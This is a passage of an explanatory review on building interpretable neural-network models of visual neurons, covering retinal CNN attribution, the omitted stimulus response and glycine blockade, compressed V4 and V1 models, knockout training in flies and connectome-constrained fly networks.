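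This is a reasonable standard for a good match, and both sides of the comparison take the best of many candidates. But it doesn't show how well a wrong network would do. Many interneurons have a receptive field with a centre, an opposing surround and one of a few time courses, so 16 plausible filters never fitted to a retina might also match interneurons well. Running the same search on such filters would show how much of the match comes from the fitting. The team also pooled the results for networks fitted to photographs and networks fitted to white noise, although the two kinds of network differ in what they can reproduce, as shown below.

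Other evidence makes it less likely that the matches arose by chance. Refitting the network from different random seeds produced similar units and similar matches. The units that best matched real interneurons were also the most likely to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas. In 2018, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the subunits of a two-stage model with bipolar cells mainly by the shape of their receptive fields. The 2023 comparison is more demanding because it matches responses from moment to moment.

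A close match doesn't show whether a first-layer unit behaves like a bipolar cell, an amacrine cell or a mixture of the two. Some amacrine cells resembled first-layer units, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues say that a layer need not correspond to bipolar cells or to amacrine cells. Model units can also excite one target and inhibit another, which few retinal cells do.

### Dividing a response among the units

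To find out which units produce a given response, the team used integrated gradients, an attribution method. It fades the stimulus in from a grey screen and measures how much of the rise in firing comes through each unit.

Write the stimulus as *s*, with grey as zero, and let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1, so that $\alpha s$ is a faded version. Unit *i* has activity $z_i(\alpha)$, and the rest of the network turns all these activities into a firing rate $r = F(z_1, z_2, \ldots)$. By the chain rule, the firing rate changes along the way as

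$$\frac{dr}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{dz_i}{d\alpha}$$

If a grey screen evokes no firing, integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$r(s) = \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{dz_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The contribution $A_i$ is the sensitivity of the output to unit *i* times the change in that unit, summed along the path. The contributions add up exactly to the response. Because the first-layer filters are linear, a unit's activity changes at a constant rate as the stimulus fades in, so $A_i$ is the unit's total change times the output's average sensitivity to it.

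Take a made-up network with two units and the output

$$r = \max(0,\; 2z_1 - z_2 - 3)$$

The full stimulus brings $z_1$ to 4 and $z_2$ to 2, so the response is 8 − 2 − 3 = 3. Along the path, the expression inside the brackets is $6\alpha - 3$, which is below zero until the stimulus is half faded in, so neither unit affects the output during the first half. During the second half, the sensitivities are 2 and −1, so they average 1 and −0.5 over the whole path. The contributions are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × (−0.5) = −1, which add up to 3. Multiplying each unit's final activity by its weight would give 8 and −2, which add up to 6 instead of 3 because this leaves out the threshold.

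A unit's attribution does not predict how the response would change if the unit were removed. Deleting unit 2 would raise the response by 2, from 3 to 5, although its contribution is only −1. The contributions also depend on the path. Raising unit 1 all the way before unit 2 would give contributions of 5 and −2. The straight path from grey is a sensible convention because it treats the units alike, but nothing about the retina favours it over other paths.

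A positive contribution can come from a release from inhibition. Suppose a unit has a weight of −1, and the stimulus lowers its activity by 2 while the output stays above its threshold. The unit's contribution is (−2) × (−1) = +2. In a retina, this unit could be an amacrine cell that has stopped inhibiting the ganglion cell. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call every positive contribution "excitation", so their term includes this case.

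### Reducing the network to a few units

The first layer has far too many units to list in an explanation. In 2019, Tanaka and colleagues, from the same group, devised a way to shrink the network separately for each stimulus. When the whole screen flashes, all units of one type have the same activity, so their contributions can be added into one total for each of the eight types. For a moving bar, only the positions along the bar's length are interchangeable, which leaves 8 × 36 = 288 totals. The researchers then keep the types with large contributions, connect them directly to the ganglion cell with weights taken from the attribution, and check whether this small network still shows the response.

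They tried this on latency coding, in which ganglion cells respond sooner to a larger change in brightness. The reduced network had a fast OFF pathway that excited the ganglion cell and a slow ON pathway that inhibited it slightly later. A larger drop in brightness strengthened the late inhibition, which cut off the end of the response and made it peak earlier. Physiologists had already proposed an explanation based on the same two pathways.

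The 2023 analysis found instead that delayed inhibition from both ON and OFF units shifts the peak. This better fits an older experiment, in which latency coding in the OFF pathway persisted when a drug blocked the ON pathway. A reduced network that reproduces a response may therefore still omit part of what causes it.

### Dependence on the fitting stimuli

The 2023 team also tested their networks on artificial stimuli that retinal researchers had used for decades, none of which had been used to fit the networks. The table compares networks fitted to photographs with networks fitted to white noise.

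| Response of real ganglion cells | Fitted to photographs | Fitted to white noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fire twice per cycle when a grating's stripes swap places and back | Present | About the same |
| Activity runs ahead of a moving bar | Present | Slightly weaker |
| Fire together when a moving bar turns back | Present | Weaker |
| Switch between preferring dark and bright | Present | Weaker |
| Respond sooner to stronger flashes | Present | Much weaker |
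| Become faster and less sensitive at high contrast | Present | Faster, but not less sensitive |
| Fire when a regular flash is left out | Present | Absent |

Only the response to an omitted flash and the loss of sensitivity at high contrast depended completely on fitting to photographs, even though the photographs contained no regular flashes and no objects that moved on their own. Apparently, the fitting stimulus has to engage the parts of the circuit that the test depends on, but it doesn't have to resemble the test. In support of this, photographs produced several distinct combinations of contributions from the eight first-layer types, whereas white noise produced mostly one. The combinations behind the omitted-flash response fell within the range covered by photographs but outside that covered by white noise.

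Even the networks fitted to photographs failed to reproduce one well-known response. Some ganglion cells fire when an object moves differently from its background but stay quiet when the whole scene moves together, as it does during an eye movement. In the jittering photographs, everything moved together. The team therefore fitted new networks to responses recorded during films of swimming fish, and these did distinguish the object's motion from the background's. The model didn't need another layer to reproduce the response, and its absence from the original networks didn't mean that salamander ganglion cells lack it.

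### The omitted stimulus response

If a screen flashes regularly and then stops, some ganglion cells fire a burst after the next flash was due. *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information* recounts that Schwartz and colleagues reported this in salamanders and mice in 2007, and found that the delay of the burst increased linearly with the time between flashes. Such timing doesn't require anything like expectation, though it can look as if the retina expects the next flash. The same paper mentions a similar effect in the growth of slime mould when the temperature or moisture varies regularly.

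Suppose flashes come every 100 milliseconds and the burst peaks 250 milliseconds after the last flash, which is 150 milliseconds after the missing flash was due. With flashes every 150 milliseconds, a cell that keeps the same delay from the missing flash will peak 300 milliseconds after the last flash. The period and the time from the last flash to the peak both grow by 50 milliseconds, so a graph of that time against the period has a slope of 1. A cell that only reacts to the end of the flashing would peak at 250 milliseconds both times, giving a slope of 0.

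The burst is easy to explain. Many cells have a biphasic filter, which responds in one direction and then in the other, so the cell rebounds when the flashes stop. The slope is harder to explain. One theory proposed that bipolar cells oscillate in time with the flashes, but recordings from bipolar cells showed no such oscillation. Another theory combined an ON and an OFF pathway, but this shifted only the start of the burst, not its peak.

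Tanaka and colleagues offered an explanation based on three pathways, one OFF and two ON, which they call bipolar cell pathways. The OFF pathway produces the small responses to the individual flashes, and the two ON pathways together produce the burst. One ON pathway has a filter that peaks early and has a long tail, so it adds up several recent flashes and responds more strongly when they come quickly. The other has a filter that peaks late and has a short tail, so it responds only to the last flash, whatever the flash rate. The early ON pathway therefore adds a lot to the burst after a fast train of flashes but little after a slow one, so the burst peaks earlier after a fast train.

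The 2023 version also has three pathways, but two are OFF and one is biphasic ON. The ON pathway and one of the OFF pathways drive the burst, and the balance between them sets the delay. A small network of only these three pathways reproduced the main features. Across the full network's model ganglion cells, the slopes centred near 1. The networks fitted to white noise had no biphasic ON unit, which would explain why they didn't respond to the missing flash. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' testable hypothesis is that the response arises from "at least two OFF bipolar pathways and a biphasic ON bipolar pathway".

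The same group, with the same method and nearly the same network, had arrived at a different set of cells. Part of the difference may come from labelling. The 2019 paper calls a unit ON if its response to brightening raises the ganglion cell's firing, which depends on both the unit's filter and its weight. In its analysis of latency coding, the 2023 paper labels a unit by its own response. A unit that responds to darkening and has a negative weight would therefore be ON by the 2019 rule and OFF by the 2023 rule. If labels don't account for the whole difference, the explanation depends on which fit the researchers happened to analyse. Tanaka and colleagues had suggested checking whether the same reduced networks appear with other seeds, architectures and recordings.

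Both versions attribute the changing delay to bipolar pathways with different timing. Taken literally, this explanation implies the slope should stay near 1 when a drug blocks inhibition from amacrine cells.

### Blocking glycine in the mouse retina

Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, ran this kind of experiment on mouse retinas in a dish. They showed trains of 12 dark flashes, each 40 milliseconds long, at five rates from 6 to 16 per second. After the trains ended, 143 ON cells fired. In 40 of them, the delay before firing grew with the flash period at a slope of at least 0.7, the team's criterion for an omitted stimulus response. The team then added strychnine, which blocks the effect of glycine, the inhibitory transmitter that some amacrine cells release.

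The cells still fired after the train, but the delay no longer tracked the period. In the 12 cells analysed, from three mice, the average slope of delay against period fell from 1.13 to 0.07. The period grows by about 104 milliseconds from the fastest train to the slowest, so a slope of 1.13 makes the peak about 118 milliseconds later, and a slope of 0.07 makes it about 7 milliseconds later. The drug hardly changed the timing after the fastest train but made the peak come much earlier after slow ones.

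The cells varied a good deal, since the standard error of 0.18 with the drug implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 across 12 cells. Choosing cells with a slope of at least 0.7 also means a second measurement would probably have been somewhat lower even without strychnine. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a drop of more than 1.

The team also found limits to what the retina can time. When each flash lasted half the period instead of a fixed 40 milliseconds, cells still fired at the end of the train, but the slope fell to −0.13. The claim that the retina predicts the next flash is therefore too broad, even for these cells.

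### A synapse that runs down

To explain the drug's effect, Ebert and colleagues built a small circuit model with three inputs to the ganglion cell: ON excitation, slightly slower ON inhibition, and OFF inhibition from a glycinergic amacrine cell. Dark flashes reduce both ON inputs. When the flashes stop, the excitation recovers while the ON inhibition is still low, and the ganglion cell fires a burst. Dark flashes also activate the OFF amacrine cell, which delays the burst until its inhibition of the ganglion cell fades, so stronger OFF inhibition makes the burst later.

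The strength changes because the synapse is depressing, meaning that it weakens with use as it runs out of vesicles, the packets in which a cell stores its transmitter. If *n* is the share of vesicles available and *p* is how far the amacrine cell's voltage exceeds its threshold, then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = k_{\text{rec}}(1-n) - \beta k_{\text{rel}}\, p\, n$$

The first term refills the store and the second empties it. Under a steady drive the two balance at

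$$n = \frac{k_{\text{rec}}}{k_{\text{rec}} + \beta k_{\text{rel}}\, p}$$

The model uses $k_{\text{rec}} = 10$ per second and $\beta k_{\text{rel}} \approx 0.41$ per second per millivolt. The screen is dark 64% of the time at 16 flashes a second but only 24% at 6 a second, so if the average drive is 8 millivolts in the fast train, it should be about 3 millivolts in the slow one. The store then settles at 75% of its full level in the fast train and 89% in the slow one, which weakens the synapse by 25% and 11%. The team's full simulation gave losses of about 30% and 10%. Inhibition is therefore weaker after a fast train, and the burst comes earlier than it does after a slow one.

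Holding the synapse at a fixed strength lowered the simulated slope from 1.13 to about 0.3. The complete model has 19 parameters, and the team chose the synapse's settings by hand to produce a slope near 1, so reaching that slope is not itself evidence.

A prediction about shorter trains is better evidence. Five flashes are too few for the synapse to settle, so the model predicted that the slope would fall from 1.13 to 0.63. In the experiment it fell from 0.84 to 0.69, which is the right direction but less than a third of the predicted change, and the data came from one mouse. The team also could not remove the depression from a real synapse without changing the synapse's strength. The experimental evidence that the timing needs glycinergic inhibition is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a depressing synapse provides it.

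### Which network the criticism applies to

In their discussion, Ebert and colleagues reject an explanation from a deep network that adds up several excitatory inputs with different time constants. They cite the 2019 paper by Tanaka and colleagues but not the 2023 paper, and their description of two ON bipolar cells fits only the 2019 version. They find it hard to judge whether the network has the right slope, and they consider a purely excitatory mechanism inconsistent with their drug experiment. They suggest that the network's components mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells.

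The doubt about the slope doesn't apply to the 2023 version, which reports slopes near 1. The objection to excitation applies only partly, because an attribution counts a release from inhibition as positive. In the circuit that Ebert and colleagues propose, such a release drives the burst. Much the same is true of the 2019 paper, whose weights also describe a unit's net effect through all the later layers.

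The experiment contradicts the assumption that the model's first-layer units represent bipolar cells. The 2023 paper makes this assumption when it states its hypothesis, although it warns elsewhere that layers and cell classes need not correspond. If "bipolar pathway" is replaced with "first-layer unit, which may be partly amacrine", the strychnine result no longer contradicts the hypothesis. But the hypothesis then no longer predicts what strychnine should do, and is much less useful as a claim about cells.

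The network also has no synapses that weaken with use. Its only memory is in the first-layer filters, so at best it can imitate this synaptic depression with a long filter tail that adds up recent flashes. The short trains can distinguish the two mechanisms. At 16 flashes a second, the mouse cells peaked at least 142 milliseconds after the last flash ended. A 400-millisecond memory then covers at most five flashes, so a network of this design receives the same input at that moment whether the train had five flashes or twelve, and it should respond in almost the same way. The mouse cells fired less after five flashes than after twelve at most rates, and their slope was lower, which favours a slower process such as depression. However, the differences in delay at individual rates were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

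### Weighing the objections to the mouse experiment

The networks describe salamander retinas, but the drug experiment used mice. According to Meister, vertebrate retinas follow the same principles with different circuit parameters. *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain* adds that researchers often identified principles in the salamander first and later confirmed them in other species. So if glycinergic inhibition matters in mice, it probably has a counterpart in salamanders. But the cells that set the delay of one particular response could well differ between the two species.

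The type of ganglion cell may matter as much as the species. Nearly all the cells the networks describe are OFF types, while the mouse experiment concerned ON cells responding to dark flashes. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't explain a similar response in OFF cells.

Strychnine also reaches the whole retina and probably raises the resting activity of many cells. The researchers argue that this would shift the delay by the same amount at every flash rate and so would not change the slope. This is plausible but not certain, because a change in resting activity can affect cells with thresholds by different amounts at different flash rates. A drug that blocks GABA, the other main inhibitory transmitter, gave confusing results. A few cells lost the tracking and others lost the burst altogether, so the tracking may not depend on glycine alone.

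The mouse result agrees with an earlier experiment by Schwartz and Berry, in which blocking inhibition from amacrine cells had no effect on the omitted stimulus response. They recorded only whether the response occurred, not whether its delay followed the flash period, and in the mouse the response also still occurred under strychnine. Neither experiment shows what happens to the slope in a salamander. Repeating the strychnine experiment in salamanders, at several flash rates and with OFF cells included, would test the 2023 hypothesis directly. The result would support the bipolar account if the slope stayed near 1 and refute it if the slope was near 0.

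### Later work on amacrine cells

Researchers still understand little about what most types of amacrine cell do or how they connect, according to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a 2025 review by Calbiague-Garcia, Varro and colleagues. The review shares two authors with the strychnine study. Mice have about 60 types of amacrine cell. Glycine comes mainly from those with narrow dendritic trees, and anatomists have described 12 types of these. The strychnine experiment therefore narrows the search for the cells that set the delay but leaves many candidates.

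In *Interpreting convolutional neural networks to study wide-field amacrine cell inhibition*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) also inferred inhibition from networks fitted to ganglion cells, using marmoset retina. For each cell, they computed the most exciting input, then searched for a surrounding pattern that would suppress the predicted response. The best surrounds reduced it by 10 to 30%, but the strength of the suppression and how well it generalised varied with the architecture and the dataset. The researchers therefore recommend caution and treat the surrounds as hypotheses for experiments to test.

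Meister doubts that searching for the responsible cells is the right approach. He argues that the retinal circuit works as a whole and that nobody can usefully assign parts of its function to particular cell types. Horizontal cells, for example, sharpen spatial contrast and are also essential for processing colour. One type of amacrine cell drives certain bipolar cells in dim light, and the same bipolar cells drive it in bright light.

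These examples are a good reason not to say that a type of amacrine cell "is for" timing missing flashes, but a weaker reason to avoid claims about what a cell type contributes under stated conditions. Meister himself explains direction selectivity largely by inhibition from starburst amacrine cells on one side of the ganglion cell. A similar claim about missing flashes would include the amacrine type, the ganglion cells it inhibits, the flash rates, and a prediction of how far the slope falls when only that type stops releasing glycine.

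## Making model parts correspond to neurons

The researchers who studied the salamander retina looked for matching cells only after fitting their network, which left it unclear what its units stood for. Other researchers design the model from the start so that its parts are easier to match with cells. Some compress a large network until a person can follow each step. Others silence a type of cell in an animal, then train the model on that animal's behaviour with a chosen unit removed. Still others copy the model's connections from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

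### Compressing a model of V4

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, began with a network of 60 million parameters that predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V4. They compressed it into models with roughly 12,000 parameters each and comparable accuracy. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, had already proposed compressing V4 models to make them easier to interpret.

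*Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, the 2023 preprint of the V4 study by Cowley, Stan and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The team fitted the large model to 44 recording sessions in which three monkeys saw about 78,000 different pictures. For the median neuron, the model accounted for 60% of the explainable variance, compared with 45% for a linear mapping from a standard object-recognition network. A network with five layers of 100 filters, trained directly on the recordings, accounted for only 11% because it fitted the noise.

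The team therefore used distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. They ran 12 million photographs through the large model and trained the small network to reproduce its predictions for one neuron. These predictions contain no trial-to-trial noise, and the team could generate as many as they needed.

The team then pruned filters that contributed little to the output, retrained the rest, and repeated this until accuracy had fallen by 5% relative to the large model. This produced a separate compact model for each neuron. These models had a median of 164 filters and accounted for 55% of the explainable variance. The large model had about 150,000 filters, roughly 900 times as many, which may be why Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* gives the compact model's size as about 1/1,000 of the original.

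A distilled model learns from the large model's predictions and can therefore copy its errors. To check for this, the team used the compact models to choose pictures for later recording sessions. The photographs with the highest predicted responses made V4 neurons fire about 2.4 times as much as random photographs did, and synthetic pictures about 2.5 times as much. The models had predicted clearly stronger responses to the synthetic pictures than to the chosen photographs, so they overestimated the advantage of pictures unlike photographs. The team also altered photographs so slightly that they looked almost the same. Alterations designed to raise a neuron's response increased it by 84% on average, and those designed to lower it reduced it by 33%.

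These results are good evidence for claims about what the neurons respond to, but they don't test whether the steps inside a compact model resemble the steps in the brain.

### Shared filters and consolidation

The compact models have many filters in their first three layers and far fewer in the last two. Models of different neurons have similar early filters but different later ones. Cowley and colleagues call the narrowing after the third layer "consolidation". They propose that V4 neurons acquire their different preferences at this stage by combining a common set of simple features in different ways.

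To test whether the neurons could share their early filters, the team built one network for all of them, with common filters in the first three layers. Ten filters per layer were enough to predict the neurons better than the object-recognition network did, and accuracy levelled off at about 50 filters per layer. Random filters in those layers did worse, so the choice of filters matters.

This shows that accurate models of many V4 neurons can share their early stages. It is weaker evidence that the neurons share inputs, because every compact model had learned to imitate an output of the same large network, which may partly explain why their early filters are similar. The team found that their pruning method didn't explain the narrowing, but all the compact models started with five layers, and the narrowing might happen at a different depth in a network with eight.

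### How the dot detector works

One compact model responded most to three or four small dots, and recordings confirmed that V4 contains neurons with similar preferences. The model had no dot-shaped filters, although these would be an obvious way to produce such a preference.

To find where the preference for small dots arose, the team removed filters one at a time and measured whether the response still depended on dot size. Removing one filter in the fourth layer almost eliminated this dependence. In the third layer, removing 40 of the 54 filters together had little effect, which left about ten that mattered. The team then traced the activity through six of these.

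Four of the six respond to the curved corners of a dot (top left, top right and so on) and excite the next stage. The other two respond to large edges and inhibit it. The model adds the six outputs at each place in the image and sets any negative total to zero. In simplified form, with *E*(*p*) for the excitation at place *p* and *I*(*p*) for the inhibition, the output is

$$\sum_p \max\big(0,\; E(p) - I(p)\big)$$

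When the dot is small, the signals from its four corners land on the same place and add up. The corners of a large dot are too far apart for their signals to add up, and its long edges also cause strong inhibition. A tiny dot causes too little excitation. The numbers in the table are made up to show the effect.

| Dot | Excitation at each active place | Inhibition at each active place | Active places | Output | Output without inhibition |
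|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Small | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Large | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

In this example, the small dot and the large dot cause the same total excitation. The model responds more strongly to the small dot only because it subtracts inhibition at every place, which removes little of the excitation when it is concentrated and a lot when it is spread out. The real compact model has later layers that may also respond more strongly to concentrated activity.

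The hypothesis is that a dot-selective V4 neuron in the brain is excited by cells that respond to small corner curves and inhibited by cells that respond to large edges. Connections between cortical areas are mostly excitatory, so the inhibition would probably pass through local inhibitory cells in V4. The preprint also predicts that the same V1 or V2 neuron contributes to V4 neurons with very different preferences.

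Weakening the inhibition onto such a neuron should raise its response to large dots much more than its response to small ones. This test would be useful but not conclusive, because a neuron that simply added up inputs from dot-shaped receptive fields with inhibitory surrounds would probably behave the same way. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to trace the cells that excite the V4 neuron and measure what they respond to. If most of them preferred whole dots to corner curves, the hypothesis would be wrong, even if the compact model predicted the neuron's firing well.

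The preprint leaves tracing and perturbation to future experiments, and the abstract of the 2026 paper still calls the mechanism a "testable circuit hypothesis". Until someone runs those experiments, the evidence that a filter corresponds to a type of cell is resemblance. The early filters look like the receptive fields of V1 and V2 neurons, but the fitting did not tie any filter to any cell.

### Small models of V1

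Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, fitted small networks directly to neural recordings, without distillation. They had enough data to do this because they showed more than 30,000 pictures to each of six mice and analysed 14,504 V1 neurons that responded reliably.

In mice, a one-layer network accounted for 61% of the explainable variance and a two-layer network for 71%. Two layers were nearly enough, since networks with three or four layers reached only 73%. The first layer needed only 16 filters. The second needed about 320 when all the neurons shared one network, but an average of only 32 when each neuron had its own "minimodel". For 166 neurons from monkey V1, minimodels needed an average of seven second-layer filters. Minimodels were as accurate as the shared two-layer networks, at 71% in mice and 56% in monkeys.

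Like the V4 models, the minimodels combine a few common filters in many different ways. They did not learn from a common teacher, so they help to address the concern about distillation. However, Du and colleagues built in the sharing by giving all the minimodels the same first layer. The minimodels worked equally well when that layer came from another mouse.

Du and colleagues used the minimodels to study texture. Some V1 neurons respond similarly to different patches of the same texture and differently to patches of another, and the minimodels reproduced this. In the minimodels, tolerance to differences between patches of the same texture appeared almost entirely at the last step, where the model pools over space and adds up the different features, rather than building up gradually from stage to stage, as is commonly thought. They therefore predict that the inputs to a V1 neuron have very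 little of this tolerance. They suggest testing this with sensors that light up when a neuron receives glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, because these can monitor many of a neuron's inputs at once. The prediction would fail if many inputs turned out to be as tolerant as the neuron itself.

### Whether a smaller model is more likely to be true

Compression does solve one problem. Pruning removes many of the redundant features that let a neuron's weights differ between equally accurate fits.

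Pruning keeps whatever the model needs to predict responses to the pictures used, but the brain didn't have to produce those responses with as few filters as possible. A mechanism that matters only for moving objects or in dim light will disappear from a model fitted to still photographs. In the retina, the smallest network that reproduced the timing of responses to flashes left out an inhibitory pathway that a later analysis found to be important.

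The size of the smallest adequate model also depends on the rest of its design. Du and colleagues fitted an older architecture to the same mouse recordings. It accounted for 61% of the explainable variance with two layers and needed three or four to reach 67 or 68%. The main reason was that it read each neuron's features from a single point, while the newer models pooled them over an area. A researcher might therefore have concluded from the older design that V1 needs at least three stages of processing, but from the newer one that it needs two.

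There also isn't always a single smallest model. *ApproxBrain* (2026) addresses a related problem, finding a small set of neurons that is sufficient for a task in a network with realistic wiring. It notes that such sets are generally not unique, and proposes reporting how much they overlap and which neurons appear in nearly all of them. Researchers could do the same for the dot detector by repeating the compression from different starting points. If the four corner filters kept appearing, the hypothesis would be more worth testing experimentally.

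A small model is therefore easier to interpret and produces more specific hypotheses, but its small size is little reason to believe they are correct. The compact V4 models also leave 45% of the explainable variance unexplained for the median neuron, and mechanisms missing from the models could account for much of that.

### Silencing cells and units together

*Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) used interventions in living fruit flies to match model units to cells. The study examined courtship, in which a male chases a female and sings by vibrating a wing. Much of what the male sees reaches the central brain through visual projection neurons. The main group of these neurons has 57 known types, most with names starting with LC. Each type's axons end together in their own small region, so it makes sense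 for one model unit to represent that type's total activity.

The team blocked the output of 23 neuron types, one at a time, and recorded 459 pairs of flies, including 75 with normal males. They used video and microphones to measure the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds and three kinds of song. They also used the two flies' positions to reconstruct what he would have seen.

The model has a vision network, a layer of 23 units and a decision network that turns the units' activity into behaviour. If *x* is what the male saw over the last 300 milliseconds or so and $u_k(x)$ is the activity of unit *k*, the predicted behaviour is

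$$\hat y = D\big(m_1 u_1(x),\, m_2 u_2(x),\, \ldots,\, m_{23} u_{23}(x)\big)$$

where *D* is the decision network. Each $m_k$ is 1, unless the data come from a male whose type-*k* cells were silenced, in which case it is 0. The team calls this knockout training. One set of parameters has to predict the behaviour of all the males, with only the zeros changing.

Suppose that in real flies, type A neurons signal the female's size and control the male's speed, while type B neurons signal her position and control his turning. A model trained only on normal males could carry either signal in either unit. If the training data also include males that lack type A neurons and still turn towards the female, the model must predict their behavior with unit A set to zero. If unit A carried her position, the model would wrongly predict that these males don't turn. Training therefore favors carrying the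 position signal in unit B.

The method can work for a cell type only if silencing that type changes behaviour. In simulations with known answers, it recovered the activity and role of the types that met this condition. If silencing a type has no visible effect, the model can't show what those cells respond to.

Silencing often changed courtship. Males without working LC10a cells often failed to start chasing, as earlier studies had found, while males without LC6 or LC26 chased more persistently than normal. Silencing any of six types, including some involved in escape, increased the share of humming song, which males usually sing close to the female. No single type was as important as sight itself, however, because blind males had larger deficits than any silenced group.

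### Checking the fly model against recordings

The team trained the model without neural recordings, so they could use recordings to test it. They imaged five of the cell types in males that walked on a floating ball while watching moving spots and a simulated female, then checked how well each type's assigned unit predicted its activity. For the simulated female, the units accounted for an average of about 35% of the explainable variance, more than the units of similar networks trained without matched silencing.

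That is impressive for a model that had learned only from behaviour. But the team chose those five types because silencing them had clear effects, so the method should work best on them, and the team did not check the other 18. The recordings also influenced the later analysis, because the team trained ten networks from different random starts and analysed the one that best predicted both behaviour and neural responses.

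Predicting each cell type's activity from a weighted combination of all 23 units instead, with weights fitted to the recordings, raised the figure to about 65%. The network evidently contained much more information about these cells than their own units did. Part of the gap may come from comparing courting males with males held in place. Some of it could also come from signals belonging to one cell type ending up in other units.

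The study's main conclusion is that the cell types work as a population. In the model, most units responded to several features of the female and contributed to several behaviours, and removing any one unit made little difference. But if training had not completely separated the cell types, the units would show the same pattern even if the real cells were more specialised.

Some independent evidence supports the conclusion. In a connectome from a female fly, 60% of the cell types that send signals to LC neurons contact at least two LC types, and 56% of the cell types that receive signals from LC neurons receive them from at least two LC types. The courtship study *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements* also found that courtship seems to depend on several LC populations, whose effects change with the behavioural context. Its interpretation differs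 in suggesting that each population probably responds to a limited set of features, which later circuits combine.

Cowley and colleagues list predictions about particular neuron types, such as that LC31 contributes to all three kinds of song and LC13 to turning. They propose testing the model by silencing or activating several types together, since it predicts which combinations should matter. This would test the population claim better than more recordings would, because broad responses alone don't show that the fly uses those responses.

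The correspondence in this model is based on matched interventions, which are stronger evidence than resemblance. It covers only the 23 units. The vision and decision networks have no realistic wiring, and their parts do not stand for cells.

### Copying connections from a connectome

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave every unit a counterpart by building the network from the fly's wiring. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. It covers the pathways that detect motion, beginning with the photoreceptors. In outline, the voltage $V_i$ of neuron *i* follows

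$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + b_i + x_i(t) + \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(0, V_j)$$

Electron microscopy gives $N_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The sign $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and comes from data on which transmitters and receptors the cells make. The visual input $x_i(t)$ reaches only the photoreceptors. Training fits the remaining parameters, which are the time constant $\tau_i$, the resting level $b_i$ and the strength of a single synapse $\alpha_{ij}$. Neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting level, and all connections between the same two types share a synapse strength, so there are only 734 numbers to fit.

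The team trained the network to estimate the motion of each part of a scene in clips from an animated film. A small decoder read the estimate from the network's activity at a single instant. The decoder couldn't detect motion, because that requires comparing different moments, so the simulated neurons had to do it.

The team used no recorded activity to build this model, so strictly speaking it is not a fitted model. They could therefore test it against all the published recordings from these cells. The team trained 50 versions from different starting values, focused on the ten that did the task best, and compared their predictions with 26 earlier studies.

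The typical prediction of these ten models correctly gave the preference for light or dark in all 32 cell types where it was known from experiments. The single best model got 30 right. The models also matched real flies on the best-known motion detectors, T4 and T5. T4 cells preferred moving bright edges and T5 cells preferred moving dark edges, while the cells that feed them had no preferred direction. In a more detailed comparison of responses to brief flashes, the models were wrong about one input to T5, Tm4, whose response to light they predicted with the wrong sign.

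To find out which ingredients produced these successes, the team left some of them out.

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether cells prefer a direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the other parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Cell-to-cell connections and signs, but no synapse counts, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
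| Connections between cell types only, with training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Models with random parameters also did well on light and dark, so the perfect score there is weak evidence that training helped. Knowing which connections excite and which inhibit is enough to predict most of these preferences. The motion results are better evidence that the wiring and the task together led to the right computation.

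### New predictions from the wiring

The models predicted light or dark preferences for the remaining cell types and suggested that five types, TmY3, TmY4, TmY5a, TmY13 and TmY18, respond selectively to moving bright edges. TmY3 is the most interesting because it receives no input from other known motion-selective cells. The prediction would be wrong if TmY3 responded equally to every direction. If recordings confirmed its selectivity, the fly would probably have a second motion pathway parallel to T4 and T5.

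Local wiring alone would not have identified these five. The team counted 19 cell types whose inputs come unevenly from several points in the visual field, which a cell needs to detect direction. The models predicted that only 12 of the 19 would be selective for direction.

Two more predictions are about T4. Experimenters had mostly studied its inputs from earlier stages. In the models, T4 cells with the same preferred direction also excite one another, which strengthens their response when a large part of the scene moves together. Weakening these connections should reduce the response to a wide moving pattern more than the response to a small one. The models also predict that the best stimulus for an upward-preferring T4 cell is a dark disc followed by a bright edge moving up, even though T4 belongs to the pathway that detects brightening. The 2024 paper presents all of these predictions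 as hypotheses for experiments to test, and its comparison with earlier recordings doesn't test them.

### What the wiring leaves undetermined

A unit labelled T4c in this model has the same connections as a T4c cell, but it may not have the same activity. Lappalainen and colleagues found three kinds of T4c response among the 50 versions. In some versions, the unit preferred upward motion, as real T4c cells do (average task error 5.297). In others, it preferred downward motion (5.316), and in the rest it had no preference (5.357). The average error was only about 0.4% higher in versions with the wrong direction than in those with the right one.

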